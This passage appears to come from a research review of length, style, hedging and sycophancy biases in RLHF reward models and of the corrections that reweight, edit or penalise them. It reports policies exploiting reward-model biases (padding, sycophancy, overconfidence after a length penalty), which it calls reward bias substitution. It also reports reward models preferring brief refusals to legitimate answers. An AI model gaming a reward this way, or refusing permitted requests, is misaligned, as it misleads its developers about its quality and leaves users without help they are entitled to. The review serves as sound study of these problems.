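The simplest change to existing data is to balance it, so that the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested this and other changes to reward model training. Few of them weakened the link between length and reward while keeping accuracy high. On the Stack dataset, balancing weakened the link, and the policy trained with the reward model wrote shorter responses that did better in a simulated preference test. On the RLCD dataset, the preference for length remained after balancing, so it can't have come only from longer responses winning more often. A correlated trait or the base model probably contributed.

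Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead calculated a separate weight for each pair in Skywork 80K. They first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the training data. If the versions that fit a pair better also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on those comparisons. The researchers calculated weights that should raise accuracy on hard comparisons and lower it on easy ones, then retrained the reward model from scratch, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs with negative weights (about 5%).

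| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted with separate targets for five subjects | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

By the same rough calculation used for the Skywork models, the first reweighting cut the advantage of an elaborate style from about 0.7 to 0.2 and left the advantage of a better response at about 0.5. Unlike the switch to Skywork V2's 26 million pairs, reweighting reduced the reward model's preference for an elaborate style without making it better at judging content.

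This is some of the best evidence that the mix of training pairs sustains a preference for style, because the responses and nearly all the labels stayed the same. However, the researchers calculated the weights from RM-Bench, so the gain on RM-Bench comes partly from fitting to that benchmark. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

The reweighting also cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons for safety prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. For these prompts, the right response is often a full answer and the wrong one a brief refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs, fewer than 3% of the total, in which a chosen answer was more than twice as long as a rejected refusal. The reward model had learned from these pairs when a long answer is better than a short refusal, but the reweighting cut their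 average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

Weights based only on length worked much worse. They made the model more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which means it had learned to score the plainer style higher. They also lowered its score on *RewardBench 2* more.

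The original weights also worked for other sizes of Gemma, raising hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. A bias may therefore depend on the combination of data and base model. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, so a developer would want to reuse them where possible.

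### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They averaged h, the list of numbers that the model's head turns into a score, over examples with a trait, subtracted the average over matching examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that stands for the trait. They then removed some or all of that direction from every new response:

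h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the response lies in that direction, and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. For example, suppose h has only two entries, 3 for length and 2 for quality, and the score is the quality entry plus half the length entry, or 3.5. If p points along the length entry and α = 1, h′ is 0 for length and 2 for quality, so the score is 2 whatever the length.

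For length, the researchers built p from padded and concise correct solutions to maths problems. On the responses in *RewardBench 2*, the procedure cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old OpenAssistant model. For Skywork's Llama-based model, one of the models that had scored padded answers lower, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. It can therefore correct a preference in either direction. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on *RewardBench 2* and rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose the best of 64 maths solutions.

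The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. The corrected models still scored a plain answer higher when they could identify the correct one, but scored a hedged answer higher when they couldn't. The models already contained information about when they were likely to be wrong, but a general penalty for hedging had hidden it. The correction also reduced position bias in three of the five models.

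Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In the test with stated levels of confidence, the full correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, the Llama-based model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

The method failed on sycophancy because Fein and colleagues couldn't make the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones, or causing other harm. They consider preferences for particular chatbots' styles similarly hard to remove, because style is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt. These results show that one direction can't separate the biases from judgements the reward model needs, but they don't show that annotators caused the biases.

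*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits the reward model's head instead of h. It learns a direction for each of several traits from Skywork 80K and reduces the head's weight on that direction, stopping when accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs drops by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it chooses edits without labels, based on which traits the scores vary with most and which edits would change the scores most.

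Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 18.0 on a test built from Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. The combination also outperformed two methods that retrain the model. A gain on the hard comparisons could come from less bias or from a bias in the opposite direction, though the limit on lost accuracy makes a complete reversal unlikely.

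### When people want the longer answer

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compare three corrections that developers can apply while scoring. One subtracts a fixed amount for every character. Another uses regression to estimate how the score depends on length, and subtracts that part. Their own method looks for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes those neurons at their median values. It changes less than 2% of the neurons. These are the results on RM-Bench for FsfairX, the reward model that nearly always preferred bold text:

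| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Regression on length reversed the bias. It raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 30 points, but losses on the others left the average unchanged. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off, mainly because it had little effect. On a second, smaller reward model, it raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 1.9 points and lowered accuracy on easy ones by 0.5.

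The same trade-off appeared in the policies. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of FsfairX to label pairs and trained Llama 3 8B on the labels. The fixed penalty lowered the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 46.9% but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. Which policy is better depends on whether the extra length was padding.

Zero correlation between length and reward may therefore be the wrong goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A better goal is to stop length from affecting the reward when the extra words add nothing, but measuring that requires judging the content, which a correction based on length alone doesn't do.

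### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one trait can make a policy exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with Skywork V2's Llama-based reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used prompts from UltraFeedback, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times.

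| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy on open questions unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores.

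The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length would not reveal. It is less clear that a bias moved from length to confidence, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and an overly strong penalty could also have lowered accuracy. The choice of reward model also matters, because Skywork V2's scores have little overall correlation with length on maths problems and only a slight one on general requests, which left little bias for the penalty to remove.

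Developers also can't easily predict how correcting one bias will affect others. In 14,375 responses to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

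The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether training with a corrected reward model will improve a policy or shift a second unwanted trait, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four starting policies for which the same corrected reward model gets identical test results. Training improves two of the policies and makes the other two worse, and in each pair it shifts a second unwanted trait in only one policy. The tests can't distinguish these cases because the test set contains no information about which responses each policy will learn to write.

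In a re-test, the regression on length cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled responses to different prompts. But a reward model only has to choose between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models now scored longer responses lower, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. The accuracy of one model's chosen maths solutions fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same re-test, improving the chosen responses for four of the five reward models.

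Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on corrections and found that none reports enough to rule out substitution. That isn't evidence that all 30 corrections failed. Twelve of the papers do report better policies, but without checking what else changed.

Some of the newer methods partly answer the objection. Ties can reduce the weight on any trait that differs between the tied responses, which leaves fewer traits for a policy to exploit. However, Moya and colleagues have tested their method only in settings that they fully or partly controlled. Liu and colleagues trained policies with BiasReducer's edited rewards and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the responses. The policies became less wordy and less sycophantic, with similar overall quality. Testing the trained policies' responses is the right approach, but those three measures could have missed a modest rise in confidence like the one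 Lamparth and colleagues found.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to select from or train at least two different policies, then checking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Passing this test would rule out a shift only in the traits the developer measured.
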